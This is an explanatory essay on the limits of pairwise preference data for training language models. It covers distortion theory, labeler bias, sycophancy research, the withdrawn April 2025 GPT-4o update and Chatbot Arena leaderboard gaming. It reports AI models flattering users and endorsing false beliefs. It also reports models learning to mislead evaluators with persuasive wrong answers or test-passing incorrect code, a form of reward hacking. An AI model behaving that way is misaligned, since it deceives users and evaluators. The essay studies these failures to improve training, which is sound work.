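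In tests of three models on two benchmarks, a method that combined ratings with comparisons came first all six times. Swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, to simulate errors, hardly changed the first method's win rate as long as it didn't rely too heavily on the ratings. The second method still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

These ratings came from GPT-4, and the theory treats them as estimates of the Bradley-Terry reward. If Bradley-Terry holds, one could eventually learn that reward from comparisons alone, so the ratings only make learning faster. Whitfill and Slocum want information that no number of comparisons would provide. Ordinary ratings may not provide it either, because a two-point improvement can be worth more on some prompts than on others.

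### Unlimited comparisons without noise

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies how much utility a developer can lose by using only comparisons. It assumes ideal conditions, in which the labeler always identifies the more useful of two responses and answers as many questions as the developer likes.

They assume that a model learns a set of strategies before preference training, and that preference training only teaches it when to use each one. The model can't distinguish some prompts from each other, so it sometimes has to use the same strategy, or the same random mixture of strategies, on prompts that need different ones.

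They compare this to an election in which the prompts are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and each group of prompts that the model can't tell apart is an electoral district. Comparisons, like ballots, give a complete ranking of the strategies on every prompt, but they don't show how much better the first choice is than the second.

Their Example 3.2 has three strategies and three prompts that look alike to the model. The following version uses illustrative numbers and names:

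| Strategy | Utility on prompt 1 | Utility on prompt 2 | Utility on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total, but it isn't the best on any prompt. A Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, gives the direct strategy 4 points, the cautious one 3 and the specialized one 2. If all pairs are equally common, RLHF ranks strategies in the same order, so it would favor the direct strategy. Nash learning would too, because the direct strategy beats each of the others on two prompts out of three.

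Changing the algorithm can't solve this. If the cautious strategy had a utility of only 0.1 on every prompt, all the rankings would be the same, but the direct strategy would be the best. An algorithm that chose the cautious strategy in the first case would have to choose it in the second too.

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. In the table, the direct strategy falls short by a factor of 1.3, but the loss can be much larger with more strategies. Zhao and colleagues build on a construction from voting theory that works roughly as follows.

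1. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts. Each group has a different strategy as its first choice, and the model can't tell the groups apart.
2. Any algorithm must use at least one of these ten favorites no more than 10% of the time.
3. Suppose that this favorite has a utility of 1 in its own group, where everything else has a utility of 0. In the other nine groups, all 100 strategies have utilities of almost exactly 0.01.
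4. Always using this favorite would give an average utility of 0.109. Always using any other strategy would give 0.009.
5. An algorithm that uses the favorite 10% of the time gets 0.019, so it falls short by a factor of 5.7.

The algorithm couldn't have known which group had strong preferences, because the rankings would look the same whichever group did. Zhao and colleagues prove that for every pretrained model and every algorithm, some set of utilities leads to a loss at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. They assume there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations. The theorem applies even if a model can distinguish many kinds of prompt.

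Noise in people's choices helps only if it has the right form. Under the rule from the start of this section, where people choose each response with probability proportional to its utility, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies. Doubling every utility on one prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the data still don't show which prompts have the most at stake. The bound on this loss is larger than the noiseless one because the utilities on each prompt no longer have to add up to 1.

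These are worst cases, and nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has, so we can't use the theorem to predict the loss in practice. Zhao and colleagues think the loss is likely to occur in reasoning. Models trained to solve hard problems often recheck their work, usually without finding an error. This resembles the cautious strategy because it is a small drawback on easy problems but helps a lot on some hard ones.

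One experiment used 50 reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model acting as the labeler usually preferred the answer without backtracking. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, since the answer without backtracking is shorter. But the experiment leaves out cases where the direct approach gives a wrong answer, which is where backtracking should win. It therefore shows that labelers penalize backtracking when both answers are correct, but not that preference training would remove it overall.

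One possible remedy is to tell labelers to declare a tie unless one response is much better. If they ignored differences of less than 0.25 in the table, the cautious strategy would tie with the direct one on two prompts and win on the third. It would also beat the specialized strategy. But the remedy works only if someone knows roughly where to set the threshold.

A more general remedy is to add some cardinal feedback, such as ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant, however many strategies there are. The number of utility questions it requires grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the original voting result, each voter answers that many questions, so a developer would still need a few ratings on every prompt.

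### When people disagree

Comparisons lose further information when they come from people with different utilities. The usual goal is then to maximize average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports this goal with the standard argument, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Anyone who rejects the independence axiom because a coin toss can be fairer than a fixed outcome will also reject this argument.

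Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

```
P(user picks y over y′) = σ( beta · [u(y) − u(y′)] )
```

In this formula and the rest of this section, beta measures how sharply users' choices respond to utility, not the strength of the KL penalty. If a user picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99% of the time, beta is about 4.6.

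Here is a population with that beta and two responses, a and b:

| Group | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of picking a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Majority | 90% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.446 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.500 |

The preference probability is exactly one half, although a has more than twice the average utility of b. Each minority member's preference is roughly 21 times as strong as each majority member's, but even a strong preference can't raise a choice probability above 1.

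Comparisons can overweight weak preferences relative to strong ones because the logistic curve is steepest where people are almost indifferent. There, a small difference in utility changes the choice probability at a rate of beta/4, or about 1.15 per unit. A full unit of utility raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.99, an average rate of 0.49, so the overweighting can be as large as a factor of 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34. If the curve were a straight line, the two rates would be equal, and a response with a higher average utility would always win more than half the time.

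The lower bound on distortion comes from adding more responses like b. Suppose there are 99 of them, and every user is indifferent between any two of them. All the preference probabilities are then one half, so unlimited data look like coin tosses, and a method can only guess which response is a. If it finds a 1% of the time, it delivers an average utility of 0.043, falling short by a factor of about 2.30. As the number of responses grows and the minority shrinks, this factor approaches

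```
(beta / 2) · (1 + e^(−beta)) / (1 − e^(−beta))
```

which is 2.34 when beta is 4.6, and close to beta/2 when beta is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this.

### The same comparisons, different losses

Nash learning attains this bound. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any two models, where U is a model's average utility:

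```
P(p beats p′) − 1/2  ≤  (beta/4) · U(p) − (σ(beta) − 1/2) · U(p′)
```

The two coefficients are the steep and shallow rates from the logistic curve. If p is the Nash solution and p′ is the model with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash solution wins at least half the time against any permitted model. Rearranging gives U(p′)/U(p) ≤ 2.34 for a beta of 4.6. The same argument works if both models must stay within a fixed KL of the reference model. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

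RLHF does worse. Without a KL constraint, their formulas put its distortion between about 3.1 and 5.5 when beta is 4.6. The next population shows how RLHF can lose more than Nash learning with the same comparisons:

| Group | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 8% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Third | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
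| Average | | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

Response a beats b 50.04% of the time and beats c 53.5% of the time, so Nash learning always gives a. But suppose 98% of the responses in the data are b. RLHF's rewards then depend almost entirely on how often each response beats b, because the data include too few comparisons between a and c to affect the rewards much. Since c beats b 50.25% of the time, slightly more often than a does, c gets the highest reward, even though its average utility is a third of a's.

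Some of RLHF's loss comes from information missing from the comparisons, which no method can recover. The rest arises because RLHF summarizes all the comparisons in one score per response. Worst-case win rate, which Nash learning maximizes, therefore gives the better guarantee about average utility, even though it isn't a grounded evaluation.

A limit on KL divergence from the reference model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with beta. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most users love response c, like response a slightly and get nothing from response b, while a small minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons pair a or b with c. Most users pick c almost every time, so the data barely show that they prefer a to b, and the minority's choices of b over c give b the higher reward. The reference model rarely gives c, and the KL limit keeps the trained model close to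 it, so the trained model can't switch to c and favors b over a.

With the shares of users in this example, response a has about 2.2 times the average utility of b when beta is 4.6, and about 220 times when beta is 10. But a beta of 10 means users pick the best possible response over the worst one 99.995% of the time, and the example requires a dataset very different from what the reference model produces. It is still an open question how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference model. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any beta. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis because both have the same optimum.

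Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't deliver more utility than RLHF for every population. Suppose the majority in the first population valued b at 0.05 instead of 0.048. Response b would then narrowly beat a, and Nash learning would choose it. Now add a third response that the majority values at 0.5 and the minority at 0. Suppose it appears in most of the comparisons, but the reference model almost never gives it. RLHF would then choose a, which has more than twice b's average utility, over b because a does better against the third response.

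The same analysis applies to leaderboards that rank models with Bradley-Terry scores, such as Chatbot Arena. Gölz and colleagues note that the top-ranked model could have much lower average utility than another model on the list. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which worries them because the ranking can depend on which pairs people see.

### More than one answer from each person

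Average utility can be high while some people get nothing, as when choosing b in the first population leaves the minority with a utility of 0. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not groups within it, and aims to give several overlapping groups the optimal guarantee at once. Training separately for every combination of groups would quickly become impractical, since ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways.

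Single comparisons are even less informative for someone who cares about how utility is distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an evaluator who cares about equality would prefer the first. Single comparisons can't show such an evaluator which response to choose, because a preference probability of one half could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong, opposite preferences.

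Two comparisons from the same person can reveal much more than one. In the population with one response a and 99 responses like b, suppose each user compares a with two of the others. If a user's choices are independent given their utilities, about 28% of users will pick a both times, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The extra 3 percentage points come from the minority, who almost always pick a, and are evidence that some people feel strongly.

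RLHF and Nash learning don't use this evidence, because both treat the two answers as if they came from different people. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both methods, however many comparisons each user makes. The bound holds for any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when that response loses a majority vote against every other response. A method that beats the bound must therefore sometimes favor a response that most people like slightly less than each alternative, because a minority likes it much more.

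Halpern and colleagues describe several results in which a little more information from each person is enough. Under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on known features of the responses, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of users' preferences, so a developer can maximize average utility or a more egalitarian measure. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can achieve a similar result. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel, and developers can record it without asking extra questions. The rankings behind InstructGPT already contained several comparisons from each person, but fitting a reward model to separate pairs discards the information about which comparisons came from the same person.

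## When do people's choices misstate their values?

Win rate counts a response as better whenever the labeler picks it, but labelers can pick a response that is worse by their own values. This problem is separate from the strength of preferences and disagreement among labelers, which earlier sections covered. Labelers overlook errors, run out of time, and like it when a model agrees with them. A model can then raise its win rate by giving worse answers, and even knowing every preference probability exactly wouldn't reveal the problem.

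### Separating goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents their goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

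Their Theorem 1 states that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help identify the reward, because the theorem holds even if the observer can predict everything the person does.

The same problem arises with preference data. In the running example, where labelers usually prefer a to b and b to c, at least three accounts of the labelers fit the preference probabilities perfectly:

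| Value of a, b and c to the labelers | How they choose |
|---|---|
| 2.60, 0.41, 0 | They usually pick the response they value more |
| −2.60, −0.41, 0 | They usually pick the response they value less |
| 0, 0, 0 | They value all three equally and choose out of habit |

Nobody would believe the second account, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't rule it out. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little to the program, so "wants a and usually succeeds" is about as simple as "wants to avoid a and usually fails". An account with no goals is probably simpler than any realistic description of human goals and biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

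To choose between such accounts, an observer needs assumptions about the person's goals or planning that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The realistic worry is a partial bias. Suppose labelers choose according to

```
P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( u(y) − u(y′) + b · [A(y) − A(y′)] )
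```

Here, u is how much the user would value a response on reflection, A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's stated belief and 0 otherwise, and b is how much agreement itself sways the user's choice. If an agreeing response beats a correcting one 60% of the time, the expression in the outer parentheses, which is the difference in u between the two responses plus b, equals 0.41. The agreeing response is therefore better by 0.41 if b is 0, but the correcting response is better by 0.59 if b is 1. More labels would measure the 60% more precisely, but they wouldn't determine b.

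One could estimate b by removing the user's belief from the prompt and asking people to compare the same two responses again. This works if the user's belief has no effect on how good each response really is. That's a safe assumption for a question about a capital city, but not when someone is asking for comfort.

### Are preferences the right target?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a true reward function, even if nobody can find it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that preferences adequately represent human values. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values cannot be compared on a common scale.

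Someone who shows a model their poem may value both honesty and kindness but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. When labeling responses, they still have to pick a winner. If they pick the honest response one day and the kind one the next, the preference probability will be near 0.5, just as if they didn't care. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Knowing that the person chose a response for its honesty would help a developer predict which responses they would endorse in other situations, in a way that the label alone may not.

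Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. We judge professionals in a similar way, and don't expect a good accountant to give clients whichever figures they would most like to see.

Their paper surveys many issues and doesn't try to argue decisively for any one thesis. A defender of comparisons can correctly reply that someone still has to judge which response a good assistant would give, and that this person can also make mistakes. But it still matters which question the labelers answer, because "Which response do you like more?" and "Which would a good doctor give?" can produce different preference probabilities. A model can therefore have a high win rate on one question and a low one on the other.

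According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so satisfying those preferences can't show whether a system respects people or shapes what they want. A chatbot that gradually taught its users to like its style would raise its win rate against the same anchor, even if its responses stayed the same.

### Agreeing with the user

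Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

Shapira and colleagues work out when this bias makes a trained model more sycophantic. They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They then calculate the logit-win rate of agreeing responses against correcting ones, which is the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if this average is positive on a prompt, agreeing responses have the higher average reward,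 and RLHF with a strong enough KL penalty makes the model agree more often. In that case, sycophancy is a way of maximizing win rate.

A mild bias in labelers' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and labelers pick any agreeing response over any correcting one 60% of the time. When beta, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 1, RLHF's target multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 39% of the time. When beta is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model agrees 96% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always agree.

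The choice of h can determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose agreeing responses beat nine-tenths of the corrections 60% of the time, but beat the remaining tenth, which are unusually clear, only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09. With a strong penalty, an objective based on plain win rate would therefore increase agreement, while RLHF would reduce it.

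Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The reward models usually favored the corrections, but the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling produced more sycophancy as N grew, while on the others it produced less. The model was explicitly instructed to agree or correct, so the share might be different for responses written without such instructions.

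They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. If so, ratings from a chatbot's users are riskier than ratings from independent labelers.

Sycophancy also has sources other than comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. They found two behaviors with different origins.

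When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted toward B. Every base model also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between kinds of claim for each of five pairs of base models and their released descendants, on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the two models agreed on which kind of claim had more influence.

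Models mostly began giving in during conversations after the base-model stage. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test usually kept their answers. The released models generally dropped more than half of their lowest-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage. Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so models that reason before answering might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic. Its effect depends largely on what the comparisons reward and what the model has already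 learned.

### Approval without correctness

People can also prefer wrong answers because they can't tell the answers are wrong. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used models that are now old, and later researchers found serious problems with it.

Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained one version of the reward model on Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 hired readers three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage in front of them. After RLHF, the readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the model was barely more accurate, if at all. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training,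 readers accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

A programming experiment had similar results. Approval rose by 14.3 points with little change in correctness, and evaluators accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found that the reward model was never given the passages. The model in training received only their opening parts, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. Neither model had much chance of learning to favor correct answers, but the reward model could still favor persuasive ones.

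Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and made a few other changes. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human readers. The original researchers told them that the information was limited by design, to reflect realistic human evaluation.

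The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the two studies together suggest that the information the judge has matters a great deal. Giving the judge the passages let a model earn a higher reward by being right, rather than only by sounding right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

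The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results had looked good. In a small user trial, whose measures included ratings and side-by-side comparisons, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

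The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT‑4o update is the clearest case of a company acting on favorable user feedback and then concluding that the feedback had misled it. But OpenAI published no win rates, and thumbs-up ratings aren't comparisons. It's also unclear whose values the ratings misstated. Users may have liked flattery in the moment and regretted it later, in which case their choices were at odds with their own values. Or they may have gone on liking it while OpenAI objected, which would be a disagreement between users and the company. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, favors the first explanation because it blames too much focus on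 short-term feedback.

### Gaming the leaderboards

A leaderboard can mislead even if every vote reflects the voter's values, because developers choose which models to enter and how to train them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could test many versions and publish only the best score.

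Choosing the model with the best score favors lucky models as well as good ones. If all the models are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two scores will on average be about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could easily be chance.

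Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a developer can benefit without private testing by publicly submitting copies of a model, even if voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and so another chance to come first. When they wrote, the top model on the Arena beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time, so a little luck could move a model several places.

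Under one proposal, each developer ranks its own models. If the votes put two of those models in the opposite order, both get the lower of their two scores. An extra copy of a model then gives its developer very little advantage, which shrinks as the number of votes grows.

Unlimited votes would remove the luck but not the advantage of training for the leaderboard's particular prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They measured each version's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

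| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. But training on the Arena data may also have improved the model's answers to the kinds of questions people ask there, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge wouldn't measure that improvement. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

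Models can remain different even when their developers compete for win rate. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to win more comparisons. If some developers can improve particular skills with less investment, they can end up with different strengths. In data from the Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, developers improved more in categories where they were behind but kept some of their advantages elsewhere.

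### Better evidence and its assumptions

A defender of preference learning can accept all of this and treat comparisons as fallible evidence that developers can improve. Each way of improving that evidence relies on an assumption that developers can't confirm from the comparisons alone.

| Remedy | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Give labelers more time and information | Better-informed choices are closer to what people value |
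| Use labelers who didn't write the prompt | They don't share the user's mistake, and they know what the user needs |
| Ask again after some time has passed | The later judgment is more trustworthy, and the model didn't shape it |
| Check outcomes, for example by running code | The check covers everything that matters |
| Penalize agreement with false beliefs | Someone can reliably recognize both false beliefs and agreement |

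The case for better information is strongest where questions have right answers, as in the experiment with full passages. Few people would say they value a wrong answer to a reading question because it fooled them. More information may not settle whether an honest or a kind response to a poem is better.

Checking outcomes can avoid human error, but developers' checks are often incomplete. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model sometimes wrote incorrect, hard-to-read programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in this experiment were also cut off, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

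Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement. On prompts with a false belief, they subtract a number λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

```
λ = beta · log( average of exp(r/beta) over agreeing responses / the same average over correcting responses )
```

If this number is negative, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, λ is 0.41, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time at any beta. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the smallest departure from RLHF's target, measured by KL divergence, that keeps sycophancy from rising. But the penalty only brings the model back to the reference model's rate, and Yao and colleagues found some deference before any fine-tuning. The penalty also requires an automatic detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

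### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In its first statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI said it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses user ratings to help teach models how to apply them.

Written principles can supply information that comparisons lack. Under a rule against flattery, the developer should treat the labelers' taste for agreement as an error, even though it affects their choices in the same way as any other taste. In the formula with b, this means that b should not count. The rule is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

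A language model can judge responses by a set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Shapira and colleagues think their results support methods like this, because a judge that follows explicit rules needn't inherit the biases of human labelers. If the judge compares pairs of responses, its choices form another preference dataset, and Zhang and Ranganath's theorem still applies. Win rate then measures how often the judge rates a response as following the principles better than its competitor. The judge can still misinterpret a principle, and it may have learned to be sycophantic itself.

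Developers can also keep the human comparisons but override them when they conflict with the principles. If they lower a popular response's score because it breaks a rule, the scoring is no longer preference-consistent, so the theorem excludes it. But a developer who thinks the labelers are wrong about flattery has a good reason to score responses this way.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that rules about what a model must not do are better than preferences, because no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. This is convincing if the extra data come from the same people under the same conditions, but less so if the new labelers know the right answers, because their preference probabilities would be different. Even with prohibitions, a developer would still need some way to decide which of the permitted responses is best, since a model could avoid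 endorsing false claims by refusing to answer.

A principle also has no effect unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but none of the pre-release tests measured it specifically. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and would block a release over bad behavior even when user trials looked good.
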